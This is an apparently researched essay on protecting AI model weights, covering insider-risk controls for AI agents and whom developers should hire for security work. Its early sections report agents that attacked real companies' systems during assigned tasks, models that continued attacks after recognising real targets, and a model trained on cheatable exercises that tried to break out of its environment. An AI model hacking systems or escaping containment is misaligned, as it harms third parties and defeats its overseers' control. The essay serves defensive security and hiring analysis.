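The models in these four cases entered other companies' systems from outside, so they weren't strictly insiders, and none took weights or had access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. The incidents matter for weight security because they show that a model can do serious damage while trying to complete an assigned task. An agent already working inside the developer wouldn't need to break in. Alongside ordinary theft, Anthropic now lists the danger of its own models hacking their way out of its systems and of attackers using its models or others to get in.

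### Which insider controls carry over

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. A model can pose this risk without being malicious. For example, an agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions might follow them with all the permissions the company gave it.

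Companies have decades of experience with powerful insiders, and four of their standard controls also work for agents, with some changes:

| Control | For an employee | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access only to what the job requires | Access only to what the current task requires, enforced by software outside the model |
| Logging | A record that investigators can consult later | A record the agent can't alter, which other software checks while the agent works |
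| Two-person approval | A colleague confirms a risky step | A human confirms it, since another copy of the same model may make the same mistake |
| A way to stop the task | A manager suspends the account | Software blocks a dangerous action before it runs, and an authorised person can halt the task at any time |

Nadella's essay puts most weight on the first row. Nadella argues that the rules about what a model may do have to sit outside the model, and traces this idea to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. A network administrator can apply this principle without knowing why the model does what it does. Anthropic has followed a similar approach by running its most autonomous internal agents in isolated environments or automatically checking their actions, and by using software to review changes to its infrastructure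 code before they take effect.

Caps on outgoing data and narrow interfaces to the weights also carry over to AI agents with inside access, because they limit what an insider can do regardless of its motives.

### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Other insider controls do depend on people's motives. Employers check a candidate's history, notice when an employee becomes resentful or falls into debt, and rely on the fear of prison. A model has no career to lose, and its past behaviour in tests may not predict what it does in an unfamiliar situation.

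Speed is another difference. The public software registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, so a manager who checked on the agent once a day would have been too late. For its high-risk tests, Anthropic has since deployed software that blocks a dangerous action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Agents also produce more records than people can read. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and left a transcript, but Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August. In Anthropic's largest search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about 77 working years, so Anthropic used Claude to do it. Nadella warns that this approach can leave a company with one model it doesn't understand monitoring another. He recommends using different models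 and never letting one verify its own work.

A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. All the copies share the same weights and probably many of the same weaknesses, whereas an employee who takes bribes may have honest colleagues. In one of the exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs.

Copying does help investigators, though, because they can put a model back in the same situation as often as they like. In one run, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in that run, it usually continued the attack, so the encouraging first result was probably luck.

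Rerunning a model is fairly easy, but interpreting the results takes machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's researchers changed the evidence in the transcripts to see whether the models would act differently, and checked whether the models' internal calculations matched their written reasoning. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. A security investigator could have reconstructed every step of the original attack from the logs without learning how likely the next model was to repeat it.

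Nadella's comparison isn't meant to answer that question. The essay sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" to focus on containment, and it acknowledges that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, or fully rely on the reasoning it writes down. It is also addressed to companies that use models. A company that builds them can also change how it trains them.

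Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises contributed to the incidents, particularly exercises that a model could pass only by cheating or that rewarded cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such exercises. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems more than Anthropic's released models did. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises it was using in training for problems of this and other kinds. Access controls can limit the damage a badly trained model does, but the people who train it have to fix the exercises.

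## Who should be hired

Containing an AI agent and repairing its training take different expertise, and a developer needs people with both. The fourth premise is that a security professional learns the necessary AI faster than an AI specialist learns security. If so, developers should recruit mainly from the security industry and teach the new staff about models. Otherwise, they might do better to retrain some of their own machine-learning engineers.

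### How the advice developed

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people with a technical background who already worried about global catastrophes consider training in information security, perhaps on a top team at Google or in an intelligence agency such as the NSA. Today's advice describes a move in the opposite direction. They made the suggestion in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. They expected the training to be very challenging and didn't know how many people would succeed.

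They wrote the post partly because Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and hadn't been able to hire one. The obstacles had nothing to do with machine learning. Senior people in the industry described a "seller's market", in which good candidates could choose between offers to run large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's needs were unusual and didn't match a recognised job title, so taking the job might not have helped a candidate's later career. The foundation also knew too little about security to judge candidates easily.

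80,000 Hours' earlier career review, written by Bloomfield, covered security work at all kinds of important organisations, including AI companies. It favoured broad defensive skills, such as securing laptops, cloud accounts and applications, because a small organisation can often afford only one specialist. It suggested that students take at least one machine learning course, but put more weight on understanding what the employer is trying to achieve.

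A reader of Bloomfield's review asked why organisations couldn't simply hire ordinary professionals and explain their needs. Someone replied that a company with altruistic goals had tried this. The company explained its motives clearly to its security contractors, but they still wrote policies to reassure business customers, including a warning to staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a newcomer may need to learn more than how models work. Someone used to protecting customer records may also have to adjust to working at an AI developer, where the worst outcome is that someone copies a single file.

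In the 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said there was "an enormous need" for people who understand cyber and physical security well. Nevo particularly wanted people willing to prepare for future models instead of practising business-as-usual security. Nevo didn't compare how long each field takes to learn.

80,000 Hours makes that comparison in its 2026 review. It argues that AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and that an attacker's way of thinking takes practice. It adds that security professionals can save the field from reinventing existing security work, because most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and some don't notice when their ideas repeat that work. According to the review, a basic understanding of AI systems helps but is "emphatically not required".

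The same review says new approaches are needed because of the speed and scale of AI progress and the technology's unusual properties. The field is short of people everywhere, but most of all in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking that a company or country is keeping to an agreement about AI). The review adds to this list "the rare person" who combines deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning.

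These statements are compatible if they refer to different jobs. A network engineer can start on familiar work and learn about models along the way, while someone designing a new kind of protection may need to understand both security and AI models from the start. The review also covers much more than theft, including controlling misaligned AI and verifying treaties. It excludes jobs that look like "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools", which it describes as useful but less neglected. Many jobs protecting weights may fall into that category, so the need for new approaches could be smaller for weight protection than for AI security as a whole.

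### The case for retraining machine-learning engineers

RAND remarks that attacking the ML stack may take less skill at finding vulnerabilities and more knowledge of machine learning. If so, defenders who test the stack may need the same mix of skills. However, RAND was describing attackers, who need to find only one flaw. Defenders also have to decide which flaws matter, fix them without stopping the service and notice when somebody exploits one.

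There are arguments for retraining besides RAND's remark. A machine-learning engineer who has worked at the company for years knows where checkpoints accumulate and which restrictions researchers would try to get around. The company also knows the engineer better than it would know a new security hire. A new hire soon learns where the defences are weakest, which is one reason Zabel and Muehlhauser were particularly cautious about whom they hired.

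Retraining also increases the total number of defenders, whereas hiring an experienced security engineer from another developer only moves one within the industry. One reader of the 2019 post commented that it had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. A developer could offer its own staff a similar rotation, supervised by an experienced security engineer. Anthropic temporarily moved product engineers to security and related work in 2026, which shows that a large company can redeploy engineers quickly, though not how much security they learned.

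AI tools may shorten the training a new hire needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got working exploits from Claude Mythos Preview overnight. But while a model can find flaws for a machine-learning engineer, it can also explain a training pipeline to a security engineer, so it is unclear which engineer gains more.

The main objection is that AI specialists would need to develop a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. 80,000 Hours thinks they don't have time to do this, given how urgent the problems are. It contrasts the security mindset with the "builder's" mindset of many researchers and entrepreneurs. For example, an engineer who designs an interface to the weights may check carefully that it supports every planned experiment but never ask what a dishonest colleague could do by calling it a million times.

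Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), looked for what was holding back work on securing AI infrastructure, including model weights, and identified shortages of both security and machine-learning expertise. The most important shortages were of mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, large cloud companies or national security; people who have worked in depth with machine-learning systems; and people who can write standards or persuade policymakers to adopt them. Chaver had left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, so the shortage of machine-learning engineers appears even in the part of the field closest to ordinary security.

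Much of the disagreement is over what "necessary" means in the premise. A security engineer may be able to learn what a checkpoint is in an afternoon, but learning to tell whether a mismatched token came from a rounding error or an attempt to steal the weights could take far longer, and a general course is unlikely to teach it. The premise is plausible for most jobs because they require a lot of security knowledge and only a little AI knowledge. There is no obvious reason to expect the security professional to learn faster when a job requires a lot of both.

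### The lack of data

The advice is based on the judgement of people who know the field. Zabel and Muehlhauser drew on one unsuccessful search and conversations with people in the industry. Nevo reported what AI security specialists say they want. 80,000 Hours based its review on what it calls an in-depth investigation, but gave no figures for how long either kind of retraining takes. Chaver described the Coefficient Giving investigation as "relatively shallow".

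A proper test would compare experienced security engineers who learn how a developer trains and serves models with experienced machine-learning engineers who learn security. After a year, each group would protect a similar system, and an outside team would try to steal a dummy weights file from both. None of these authors cites such a comparison. Even a record of how long new hires took to become useful would be better evidence than anyone has offered so far.

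In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that about 3 to 15 security experts were needed in jobs focused on reducing catastrophic risks. They thought it more likely than not that the number would exceed 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would exceed 75. Chaver has since estimated that about 120 people have made significant contributions to securing AI infrastructure against such risks, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. The first estimate counts jobs that organisations would like to fill and the second counts people doing the work, but the field has still grown about as much as the forecast suggested. This growth supports the advice to enter the field, but not the claim about which group learns faster.

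### What job postings ask for

Employers' requirements offer an indirect test. If developers thought machine learning was hard to pick up, they would presumably demand it from applicants. Six detailed postings, all from Anthropic, cover a wide range of security work:

- Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* runs six-month experiments with new defences, such as research that never touches raw weights.
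- Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) builds systems that control access to weights and other sensitive assets.
- Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) protects employees' devices and accounts.
- Anthropic's *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) decides which weaknesses to fix first.
- Anthropic's *Security Engineer*, a threat-intelligence job, tracks the groups most likely to attack an AI developer.
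- Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* examines logs and interviews employees.

| Job | Experience sought | Machine-learning experience | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Labs | 7 years in software or security | Preferred | $405,000 to $485,000 |
| Software security | 8 years in software, with deep security expertise | Unmentioned, though work on large AI or cloud systems is an advantage | $405,000 to $485,000 |
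| Corporate security | Hands-on work securing devices | Unmentioned | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Risk engineering | 8 years in software or security | Unmentioned | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Threat intelligence | 5 years in threat intelligence or similar work | Preferred, as part of experience defending research systems | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Insider risk | 5 to 8 years in investigations or similar work | Unmentioned, though work at an AI company is an advantage | $245,000 to $305,000 |

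None of the six job postings requires machine-learning experience. Two list it as preferred, and four don't mention it. In four of the six, Anthropic prefers candidates who have used language models to speed up their work. That is a different skill, because an investigator can use a model to summarise logs without knowing how it was trained.

The Security Labs job is the most closely connected to models. The engineer works alongside the teams that train and run them, finds out which research would become impossible under extreme isolation, and measures the lost productivity. Even for this job, Anthropic prefers but does not require machine-learning infrastructure experience. It asks for enough to have "grounded conversations with researchers about what their workflows actually need", and the researchers supply the rest of the expertise.

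This pattern fits the fourth premise, but it has another explanation. Anthropic already employs many people who understand models, so its security team may need to learn very little machine learning, and the company can hire for the security skills it lacks. A bank might also hire security engineers with no lending experience, but that wouldn't prove lending is easy to learn.

The sample is also small and comes from one company. Even if the six jobs were a random sample of security jobs at frontier developers, up to about 39 percent of all such jobs could require machine learning, by the same calculation applied earlier to the 16 breaches. Anthropic also encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so the line between a requirement and a preference isn't strict.

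Other recruitment is broadly consistent with these six. For its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* role, OpenAI asks for at least five years in incident response or insider risk, plus broad familiarity with operating systems and cloud infrastructure. The duties cover risks ranging from theft of intellectual property to "novel risks emerging within AI infrastructure". Evidently, an experienced investigator can learn about the new risks after joining.

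For work on firmware, the software built into hardware, Anthropic requires expertise in low-level systems security and the ability to balance security against the performance that training needs. Anthropic says a job hardening operating systems involves the same trade-off. Both jobs require some understanding of how training uses a machine, but less understanding of why a model learns.

An SL5 project is also recruiting. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Member of Technical Staff, Security / Engineering / Research*, an AI-written summary, describes the job as designing secure data centres and attacking AI training infrastructure to test it. The duties clearly involve both fields, but we can't tell from them which one an applicant should come from.

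The main exception is detecting abuse, for which Anthropic looks specifically for machine-learning engineers. They train models to spot unwanted or unusual behaviour by users and companies with API access. Anthropic's listing, *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), was still on the company's job board in August 2026. jobless.dev's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* lists adversarial machine learning, reinforcement learning and interpretability among the relevant specialisms.

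### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

Developers have also hired people from intelligence and law enforcement. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

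*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports hiring figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 by the same point. Each company's 2026 figure was already about 2.4 times its 2025 total. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

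OpenAI has also raised its requirements. In early 2024 it wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, for $140,000 to $275,000, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for $230,400 to $500,000 before shares and bonuses. The investigator has to look for threats before they become incidents, gather evidence from logs and interviews, and check suppliers.

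These hires are good evidence that developers take human spying seriously, but both companies have grown quickly, so counterintelligence may not be taking a larger share of their recruitment. The motive may also be partly commercial. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush for former intelligence staff to contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which AI companies need more when their share prices are at risk. A former official who helps win a contract may contribute little to protecting weights.

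Appointing well-known former officials is even weaker evidence. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes the former deputy CIA director David Cohen. Directors and advisers can persuade a company to spend more on security, but they don't review access logs. Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence in 2026, the year its chief executive resigned over a relationship with a suspected spy. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies also need a way for others to intervene when the boss won't listen.

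Security includes several professions, though the fourth premise treats it as one. A cloud engineer, for example, can't quickly learn to interview a suspected spy. Anthropic wants three to five years' experience of investigative interviews for its insider-risk job, far more than most security engineers will ever get. For some posts, neither a typical security engineer nor a machine-learning engineer would be suitable.

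Investigators can't do the engineers' work either. While investigators try to identify a thief, engineers have to limit what the thief can reach. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after the recorder was found at OpenAI.

### What each role needs

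The ratings in the table are judgements about how much knowledge of machine learning and security each role requires, based on the tasks involved in protecting weights and on the job postings. "Basic" machine-learning knowledge means understanding what weights and checkpoints are and who uses them. "Working" knowledge means being able to follow how training and serving move data, and to discuss changes with researchers. An "expert" has trained or served large models. For security, "working" knowledge means being able to apply established methods and recognise when to call in a specialist. A large company would split most of these roles among several people.

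| Role | Security depth | Machine-learning knowledge | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and endpoint (accounts, laptops, phones) | Deep | Basic | Knowing which accounts can lead to weights |
| Insider risk | Deep, in investigations and interviews | Basic | Telling an unusual experiment from a theft |
| Physical security | Deep, in guarding buildings and finding hidden devices | Almost none | Knowing which machines hold weights |
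| Cloud and cluster | Deep | Working | Finding stray checkpoints and setting limits on outgoing data |
| Hardware | Deep, in chips and firmware | Working | Knowing which calculations a protected chip must allow |
| Inference interfaces | Working | Expert | Judging which operations could leak weights |
| Abuse detection | Working, mostly in fraud | Expert | Building classifiers and recognising what a distiller wants |
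| AI-agent security | Deep | Working for containment, expert for testing | Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation |

The table suggests hiring a security professional for everything from identity to hardware, and a machine-learning engineer for inference interfaces and abuse detection, provided that a security specialist reviews the engineer's work. This review matters most for interfaces, because the engineer may not notice that individually harmless operations can be combined to leak the weights.

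Basic knowledge of how AI researchers work is useful in insider-risk investigations. If an employee copies 200 gigabytes to another cluster at midnight, it could be the first stage of a theft or a routine transfer before an experiment. An investigator could ask a researcher, but the researcher may be the suspect's friend. An investigator who knows what normal work looks like can rule out the innocent explanation without alerting anyone.

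AI-agent security is the hardest role to fill with one person. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* describes a job at OpenAI in which the researcher treats agents as possible insider threats. The work includes planning safeguards long before they are needed, attacking systems to test them and evaluating how agents behave. A security engineer with a working knowledge of models can do the first two, but evaluating agents properly requires machine-learning research methods. Two people could share the job until more candidates have both skills.

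### A hiring order for a small team

Suppose a company of 60 people has trained a powerful model. It runs the model in a rented cloud and sells access to a few hundred businesses. Fifty employees can read the weights file, nobody works on security full-time, and the company can afford five people for this work over the next 18 months. Criminals and insiders are its most urgent concern, because even much larger developers aren't yet ready to defend against states.

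A calculation that Nevo gave in the 2024 interview helps to set the order. If a company is 98 percent sure that each of 50 people with full access won't leak the weights, and the risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98^50, or 36 percent. That leaves a 64 percent chance of a leak. The company could try to choose or supervise people more carefully, or it could give fewer people access:

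| Change | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| None (50 people, 98 percent sure of each) | 64% |
| Better vetting (50 people, 99 percent sure of each) | 39% |
| Less access (10 people, 98 percent sure of each) | 18% |

To match the effect of cutting access to ten people, vetting would have to make the company 99.6 percent sure of each of the 50. No one can measure trust that precisely, but the comparison still favours engineers who can reduce access over an investigator who studies the people who have it. A reasonable order would be:

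1. **A senior cloud and cluster security engineer.** This person finds every copy of the weights, removes access that nobody uses and gives each AI agent its own account with narrow permissions. The founders understand models better than security, so they should ask an experienced outsider to help interview candidates.
2. **An identity and endpoint engineer.** Physical security keys and company-managed laptops close the routes that thieves have actually used against AI developers. The first engineer could begin this work but would have little time left for the cluster.
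3. **A machine-learning engineer from the company's own inference team.** The first engineer can't reduce 50 readers to ten if the other 40 need the file for their research. The transferred engineer builds an interface that lets them work without it, and the security engineers try to break it. This costs the company some research time, but it doesn't have to bring in another stranger.
4. **An investigator with experience of insider risk.** By now the company has useful logs to examine and a short list of people with access. Earlier, the investigator would have had 50 people to watch and little evidence to go on.
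5. **A machine-learning engineer for abuse detection.** A few hundred known business customers are fairly easy to check by hand, so this can wait. A company that let anyone open an account would need this person much sooner, along with help from a fraud specialist.

Three of the five come from security and two from machine learning, a much higher proportion of machine-learning staff than Anthropic's postings suggest. A small team has to include skills that a large company's security team can get from colleagues on other teams.

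The company can buy the remaining skills. Its cloud provider already guards the data centre and maintains the hardware, although the company should check what the contract covers. After the third person has started, the company should also pay an outside red team to find weaknesses by trying to steal the weights. Nevo recommends that such a team combine technical, physical and human-intelligence skills, that its pay depend partly on success, and that the defenders not know what it is doing.

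The hiring order would change in some circumstances. If the company's agents could alter the systems that guard the weights, the second hire should be a specialist in agent security rather than the identity engineer, and the first engineer should block that access until the specialist arrives. If a government warned that a foreign intelligence service was approaching employees, the company should hire the investigator first, preferably someone with counterintelligence experience.
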